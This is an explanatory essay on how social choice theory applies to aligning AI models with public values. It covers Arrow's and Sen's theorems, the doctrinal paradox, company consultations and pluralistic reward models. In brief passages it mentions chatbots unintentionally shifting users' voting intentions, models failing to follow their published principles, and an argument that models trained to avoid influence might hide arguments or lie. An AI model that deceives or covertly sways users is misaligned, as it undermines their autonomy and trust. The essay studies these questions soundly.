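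(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the candidates are. It is the largest number of issues on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. Halving the permitted error takes a little more than four times as many observations. With the required number of observations, choosing the candidate that agrees with the sample most often gives a result within 2ε of the best available.

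The guarantee is weaker than the word "representative" suggests. The formula leaves c unspecified, and large neural networks are so flexible that bounds of this kind usually require far more data than anyone collects, even though such networks often generalise well. The score is also an average over everyone, so if the same 45 per cent of people disagree with the other 55 per cent on every issue, the best policy matches 55 per cent of judgments, none of them from the minority. The guarantee covers only the population and mix of issues that the researchers sampled.

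Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more possible outcomes. The rule may return any combination of rankings, but it must rank any two outcomes in one order unless the population is evenly split. No rule can do this and also meet Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows. The theorem doesn't need a condition banning dictators, because the observations given to the rule are anonymous.

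A second theorem covers rules with a restricted set of candidates. Qiu calls the order "x above y" *privileged* on an issue if any permitted result that has y above x stays permitted when the two are swapped. The impossibility arises exactly when, on at least one issue, privileged orders form a cycle of three or more outcomes. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury recommends sentences for two burglars and considers it unfair to punish the smaller theft more harshly. That constraint always allows a switch towards leniency for the lesser offender, but not always a switch back, so by itself it creates no cycle. An unrelated fraud case, where the jury may rank the sentences in any order, does create one.

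Black avoided cycles by restricting what voters prefer, whereas the restriction here applies to what the group may decide. Qiu suggests that habits a language model acquires before alignment training could restrict its policies in a similar way. This would offer little reassurance, since the model would avoid the contradiction only because it could not act on some of the public's possible wishes.

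### What happened when companies asked the public

The first large experiment was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It built on a training method in which a model evaluates answers against a *constitution*, a written list of principles. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, proposed principles on the online platform Polis and voted on one another's, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

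Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported, scoring each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 20 per cent in the other scores 0.18, while one with 60 per cent in both scores 0.36. Like Nash welfare, this method protects a group from being ignored, but it also leaves gaps where people disagree most. One rejected statement would have put the common good above individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the final list had no rule for which should prevail.

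The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained a small research model on each list. The two models were equally capable, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic did not release that model. The clearest case of public input reaching a deployed model came in 2024, when Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

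OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different design. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which the participants did not read. The researchers then compared the two rankings.

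People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the larger gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret as approval of the Spec, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data and might have matched people's rankings whatever the Spec contained. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants never voted on the amendments. OpenAI changed the Spec but did not report that any released model behaved differently as a result.

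The company returned to the same data in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 criteria, many written by the participants, for good answers to 986 prompts. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria that the answer meets. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore counts as much as one rated at 10 only by the person who wrote it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other methods are possible and may be better.

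In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The researchers built that ranking by averaging each answer's place on people's lists, which is equivalent to the Borda count. They released the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement, not as a new objective for a deployed model.

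Anthropic's 2026 consultations were less like a vote. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. One conversation led to a research experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved less on several internal tests, but Anthropic did not announce a change to a released model. Invited experts can contribute ideas that an opinion poll would not produce, but nobody chose them to represent other people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that campaigners for AI safety and regulation were sceptical of a similar meeting that both companies attended.

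### Letting a model write the proposals

Two research projects used language models to run a consultation, without trying to change how a deployed model behaves. In *generative social choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, people describe their opinions in their own words. A model then writes a short set of statements and predicts how well each person would feel represented by each one. The researchers also wanted the statements to represent sizeable minorities. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If 20 people would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them must be represented by a statement she rates that highly.

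In the 55/45 profile, this would force the set to include both A and B, because each side has more than 20 people. The guarantee assumes that the model can find the best statement for any group and predict ratings correctly, so the researchers also tested the method on real people. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements. Even with such a set, the developer must still choose what the model does by default.

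The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is designed to produce a single group statement. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on public policy. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise resolves the cycle. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

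More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and opinions within groups moved closer together. The preference is modest, and agreement after a discussion doesn't show whether people learned something or gave way. The more useful finding for a developer is that people can vote on a text without anyone writing all the options in advance.

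### Principles written by the developer

For now, companies write the documents themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

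The Spec also gives different people different standing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, the companies that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both. Everyone else is considered mainly through the values of care and minimising harm, and cannot give the models instructions.

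Anthropic likewise wrote its current constitution itself, though it sought comments from people in different fields and traditions. Even a public that controlled such a document would not fully control the model, because models do not always follow it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI has similarly warned that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *SpecEval* (2025) used generated prompts to test 16 models against each statement in their developers' published documents, and found Anthropic's models the most faithful.

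Others want some of the power to choose AI models' values. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe the US government's growing interest in these values and warn that regulating the content of AI constitutions would conflict with the First Amendment. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. It would consider how fast to develop AI, but the same kind of assembly could decide on a model's principles.

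### Why voting on principles can produce a contradiction

An assembly would probably vote on one principle at a time. Legal scholars have noticed a problem with this method in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. She is liable if the contract forbade something and she did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
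|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept or reject each proposition, whatever consistent opinions the judges hold. Such a rule must treat all judges alike and be *systematic*, meaning that its verdict on a proposition depends only on the judges' views about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. When the propositions are logically connected, as they are here, no such rule always gives a consistent result.

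The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Because the rule treats all judges alike and all propositions alike, only the number of votes matters. Two judges say the contract forbade the act and one denies it. The rule must accept exactly one of these claims, so it accepts either propositions with two votes or propositions with one, but not both. If it accepts those with two, the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. If it accepts those with one, the court rejects both premises and accepts the conclusion. Both results are contradictory. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges. With an even number, a tied vote makes the rule accept both sides of a question or neither.

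Now suppose 99 members of the public vote on three principles for a model:

1. The model should answer any question from an adult that is lawful to answer.
2. It should treat teenagers as it treats adults.
3. It should answer any question from a teenager that is lawful to answer.

A third of the members accept all three. Another third want adults to get every answer but want more protection for teenagers, so they accept only the first. The rest want equal treatment but think that some lawful answers are too dangerous for anyone, so they accept only the second. The first two principles pass by 66 to 33, and the third fails by the same margin. When a 15-year-old asks a risky but lawful question, the model has majority support both for answering and for refusing. In the original form of constitutional training, a model compares answers using one principle drawn at random, so which majority prevailed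 would depend partly on chance.

### Ways out

The assembly could vote only on the first two principles and derive the third. This keeps the model's reasons consistent, but it imposes a conclusion that two thirds of the members reject. It also rewards lying. If the court derives its verdict from the premises, the second judge can prevent a verdict she thinks is wrong by pretending that the contract did not forbid the act. Someone must also decide which principles are premises, which is much less obvious for a model's values than for a contract.

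Voting only on conclusions has the opposite drawback, because the verdicts need not follow from any shared principle. OpenAI's participants did something like this when they ranked particular answers. Researchers then had to infer the rules for new cases, and different rules can fit the same verdicts.

A higher threshold can prevent contradictions. Three incompatible claims can't all pass if each needs more than two thirds of the votes. If they did, fewer than a third of the members would oppose each one, so at least one member would have to accept all three and contradict themselves. But in the example, none of the claims passes and neither do their opposites, so the model gets no guidance. The threshold needed also rises with the length of the list. To rule out a contradiction that takes 50 principles to produce, each would need more than 98 per cent of the votes.

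The members could vote on the principles in order and treat earlier decisions as binding, but the order would again decide the result. If they start with the first two, teenagers get every answer. If they start with the first and third, adults get every answer but teenagers don't, so equal treatment is lost. The members could instead adopt the consistent list that disagrees least with their views, much as Kemeny's rule does for rankings. In this case, the positions of the three groups tie, with 132 disagreements each. The members could also vote on complete, consistent documents, but Arrow's theorem applies to ranking these as it does to ranking any other alternatives.

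Vague wording is an easy way to avoid a formal contradiction between principles. A principle that a model should "generally" do something can coexist with one that favors the opposite. OpenAI found that such statements allowed several interpretations and could lead to different rankings of the same answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself the product of combining principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when they conflict. The public may then approve the text but leave its interpretation to the developer or the model.

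Finally, the group could stop treating all members alike. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved in 2006 that this alone doesn't help much, because the only rules that meet the other conditions always adopt one person's judgments. A document with a single author can be consistent for the same reason that one judge can be. This consistency is an advantage of letting a company write the principles, but it comes from leaving everyone else's judgment out of the final decision.

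## Should there be a single collective objective at all?

People need a shared objective only for decisions they can't make separately. A chatbot can give two users different answers, but a hospital can't give the same liver to two patients. Some critics of social choice theory conclude that a society should let people decide as much as possible for themselves, and some AI researchers want models that serve different people differently. Both proposals leave fewer questions to settle collectively, but everyone still needs a single answer about which matters people may settle alone.

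### Buchanan's objection

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow's demand that societies be rational, because calling a group rational or irrational treats it as a being with a life of its own. He argued that if only individuals have values, there is no social preference for a Condorcet cycle to contradict, so a cycle is not a defect. *Introduction* (Suzumura, 2001), the opening chapter of a handbook on social choice, quotes the argument at length. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock repeated the point in 1962, in a chapter available as Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They argued that a group decision is just the outcome of rules that people have agreed on, and that there is no reason to expect such outcomes to form an order.

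*The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Denis, 2017) explains that Buchanan saw a merit in voting cycles. When majorities go round in a circle, every decision is provisional and the losers can hope to reverse it. Buchanan also held that markets differ from voting because shoppers never make a collective decision.

Arrow replied in 1963 that he had not attributed a mind to society. By "collective rationality" he meant only that the choices a rule produces from a given set of individual rankings should themselves fit a ranking. He also pointed out that Buchanan and Tullock attached great importance to choosing a constitution, which itself settles how a society will choose. Denis, who thinks Buchanan misread Arrow, adds that ranking the current options doesn't stop people from choosing differently later.

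In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) mentioned a 1993 theorem that establishes an impossibility just like Arrow's without requiring a society's choices to be consistent with one another. Denying that societies have preferences therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

Buchanan's objection is stronger against a reward model than it was against Arrow. Arrow asked whether a consistent collective ranking could exist, whereas developers who fit a single score create one even if the public has none. The scores can't cycle, so the people who lose have no chance to reverse the result until the developers retrain the model.

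### Two people and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, formalised the idea of a private sphere. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly, for example, should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours have a view. Sen required only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that concerns nobody else. He proved that no rule can guarantee this for every profile of individual preferences and also respect unanimous preferences.

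His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom he called Prude and Lewd:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and he chooses nobody. If the choice is between Lewd and nobody, Lewd should decide, and he chooses to read it. But both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. Whichever option society picks, it violates someone's right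 or overrules a unanimous preference.

Sen's proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition or require the collective preference to be transitive. As *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* notes, Sen required only that there be a best option in each situation. Comparing people's utilities offers a way out of Arrow's theorem but not Sen's, because Lewd's right to read a book doesn't depend on whether Lewd wants to read it more than Prude wants to prevent it.

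Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, and Prude likes that even less. So Prude has a reason to waive his right and read it himself. Sen later objected that enforcing such a bargain would mean checking what people read at home. Gibbard also showed that rights defined in Sen's way can conflict with each other even without the unanimity condition. Suppose one neighbour wants her walls to match the other's, while he wants his to be different from hers. Whatever colours the walls are, one neighbour would rather repaint, so no combination gives both what they want for their own walls.

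The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a different lesson in the same year. In his view, rights limit which social outcomes are open to collective decision, rather than helping to rank them. According to a review of Sen's work in The New York Review of Books, if you have a right to read what you like, the outcome in which you read what I choose for you is not available. Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, which leaves no collective decision to make about who reads it.

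This respects both people's rights, but both would still prefer Prude to be the reader. Sen distinguished between controlling one's private life and getting what one would choose in it, and argued that both matter. He thought a society had to decide how much priority to give personal liberty over people's other wishes, partly by asking them what priority they would accept.

Nozick's answer seems right for Prude and Lewd, because each is interfering in the other's reading. But rankings don't show which preferences interfere with other people's choices. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking discusses whether someone who buys a painting may destroy it. Art lovers who object may be meddling with private property or suffering a real loss, and somebody has to judge which. Annotators' labels are ambiguous in the same way. An annotator who marks down an explicit story may not want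 to read it, or may not want anyone to read it, and standard training treats both cases alike.

### Does this rule out one model for everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies both theorems to training from human feedback and concludes that no model can be democratically aligned with everyone. Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for narrower groups of users.

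The case for publishing the rule is sound. In Mishra's example, 30 per cent of annotators rank A over B over C, 45 per cent rank B over C over A, and 25 per cent rank C over A over B. Plurality elects B, while a runoff between the two leaders elects A by 55 to 45. (The paper swaps these winners by mistake.) Two companies with identical annotator rankings could therefore train different models, and an auditor who didn't know their rules couldn't explain why.

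Mishra goes further and takes Arrow's theorem to mean that no rule for training a model can treat annotators equally. The theorem doesn't imply this, because the Borda count treats everybody equally and fails only the independence condition. Someone who thinks that failing this condition makes the Borda count undemocratic needs a separate argument.

From Sen's theorem, Mishra infers that a democratic method can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one annotator. The theorem shows only that protecting two people will conflict with unanimity in some profiles, and Mishra's example isn't one of them. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party:

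| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | "It's complicated" | "It is fascist" | "It is not fascist" |
| Second annotator | "It is not fascist" | "It's complicated" | "It is fascist" |

Mishra lets the first annotator decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "complicated" and "not fascist". The model should then say that the party is not fascist. This respects both decisions and overrules no unanimous preference, since the two agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist". It is also hard to see why a model's public description of a party would be anyone's private matter.

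The argument for narrower models needs further premises. Sen's options describe what happens to everybody, so his theorem still applies if Prude and Lewd each have their own chatbot. If Lewd's chatbot writes explicit fiction and Prude's doesn't, both may still wish it were the other way round. Separate models settle this conflict in favour of rights, but so would a single model that let each user decide. Arrow's theorem also applies within a narrow group unless its members' preferences are sufficiently alike. Mishra therefore has to assume that people inside each group largely agree, and that each group's model has little effect on anyone else.

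Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit considered Arrow's theorem in *Aligned with Whom?*, first circulated in 2022. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by aashishreddy that compares their work with Mishra's, quotes their view that the theorem "does not imply that we need to give up on social alignment entirely". A society can agree on part of a ranking, for instance that avoiding deaths and harmful discrimination is better than allowing them. An AI system should follow that part and fall back on fundamental rights where people disagree.

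This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be aligned with society as a whole. But it doesn't settle Sen's problem, because the order in which a system applies agreement and rights can matter. If the system first discards any option that everyone likes less than another, it discards the option of Lewd reading the book, since both prefer that Prude read it. Prude then uses his right to refuse, so nobody reads the book, and Lewd has lost the right to read it, which the fallback should have protected.

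### Models that keep the disagreement

In the 55/45 profile, no single set of scores can match how often people prefer each answer, but two weighted reward models can. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 55 per cent, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 45 per cent. Daniel Halpern and others generalised this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They train a set of reward models so that, for any two answers, the share of models that prefer the first matches the share of annotators who do. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which label or which groups people belong to. They also proved that a small set of models can come close to matching the population.

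Matching the population's split on every pair of options doesn't guarantee that the models resemble real people. Every pair splits evenly if half the population ranks A over B over C and half ranks C over B over A, but also if half ranks B over A over C and half ranks C over A over B. Developers who see only the totals for each pair could train two models that both put A in the middle, even if the real population is the first one, where nobody does.

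Developers must also decide how to use the set of models. A system could pick a model at random for each request, let users choose one, or write a single answer that includes several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes similar options. A summary of several views suits a question about abortion better than it suits a request for a decision.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes *maximum equal approval* as a test for such summaries. Researchers ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer gets the highest approval possible while getting the same percentage on every side. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it, so an answer that also presents their opponents' case can do well.

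Stray was responding to a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which talking about politics with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. Stray argues against training models to have no effect on opinions, because they would learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds.

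The proposal describes the best answer in two ways, which can favour different drafts. Suppose one draft wins 70 per cent approval on both sides and another wins 85 per cent on one side and 75 on the other. Requiring equal percentages favours the first draft, though more people on each side approve of the second. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which favours the second. On that reading, the method is the worst-off rule with groups in place of people. It still aggregates opinions, requires somebody to decide which groups count as sides, and gives a side with 5 per cent of the population as much influence as one with 95 per cent.

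### When one decision binds everyone

Personalised models avoid many disputes by giving each user the answer she prefers. This works for tone, humour and most fiction. It fails when an answer to one person can harm others. If users could choose whether their model explains how to make a poison, the people who chose a cautious model would get no protection from those who didn't.

Drawing a reward model at random doesn't help either. If only 5 per cent of the models in a set would allow the instructions, someone who asks 20 times, with a fresh draw each time, has a 64 per cent chance of getting them at least once. A set of models that reproduces disagreement about a safety rule therefore provides very little protection.

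Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues therefore proposed personalisation within bounds in 2023. Governments would set the outer limits, companies would add their own, and users would adjust the model within those limits. This makes sense, but the limits form a single collective policy, and people disagree about them too. The limits also determine how much users can choose, much as Nozick's rights determine what is left for society to choose.

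Other decisions may be impossible to personalise. A car can go only one way at a junction, and a hospital's software has to put one patient ahead of another. A random choice, such as a maximal lottery, can give several views some influence across many such decisions, but each patient still gets one result. Presenting several views helps the doctors who make the decision, but they still have to make it.

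### Are preferences the right input?

Some critics object to using preferences at all, whether or not they are combined. The INET essay illustrates the problem with the biblical story of King Solomon, who had to decide which of two women was a child's mother. The mother most wants to keep her son, but would rather let the other woman have him than see him killed. The other woman most wants to have him, but would rather see him killed than give him back. The same pattern of rankings can arise in a dispute over a nature reserve. A nature lover prefers leaving the reserve alone to building a pool there, and a pool to a tennis court, while a sports enthusiast prefers the pool to the tennis court, and the tennis court to leaving the reserve alone. The rankings alone therefore don't distinguish the two disputes.

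Both disputes have the same pattern of rankings as the 55/45 profile. A rule that uses only rankings and treats all alternatives alike must therefore resolve them in the same way. But Solomon gave the child to its mother because he could tell from the other woman's ranking what kind of parent she would be, whereas nobody would treat the sports enthusiast's ranking as a reason to decide against her.

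Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind them, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They propose aligning each system with norms that its stakeholders negotiate for its social role. Students might prefer a tutor that writes their essays, for example, but a good tutor wouldn't do it. Different roles would have different norms, so no single objective would have to cover every system.

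In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI system's principles must be justifiable to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about what is valuable, and should come from a fair process that takes account of everyone's claims. A claim must be supported by a reason that others could accept. On this view, Prude's wish to control what Lewd reads counts for little. A patient's need for treatment counts even if nobody has asked her to rank the options.

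A defender of aggregation can accept much of this and reply that negotiators who disagree will still need a rule for ranking the proposed norms, and that Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. If two patients both have good claims to the same liver, a fair process must still give one of them priority. The defender can add that social choice theory isn't confined to preferences, since Sen's versions can also use information about health, opportunities and political values. Many of these criticisms are therefore reasons to improve the inputs rather than to stop combining them.

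The critics can reply that somebody must judge which claims deserve weight before any rule can combine them. The INET essay concludes that "rules of aggregation are no substitute" for this judgment. Solomon could hear each case himself, but a model that answers millions of people has to learn such judgment from examples. The people who supply the examples will sometimes disagree, and training will then combine their verdicts by some rule, whether or not the developers chose it.
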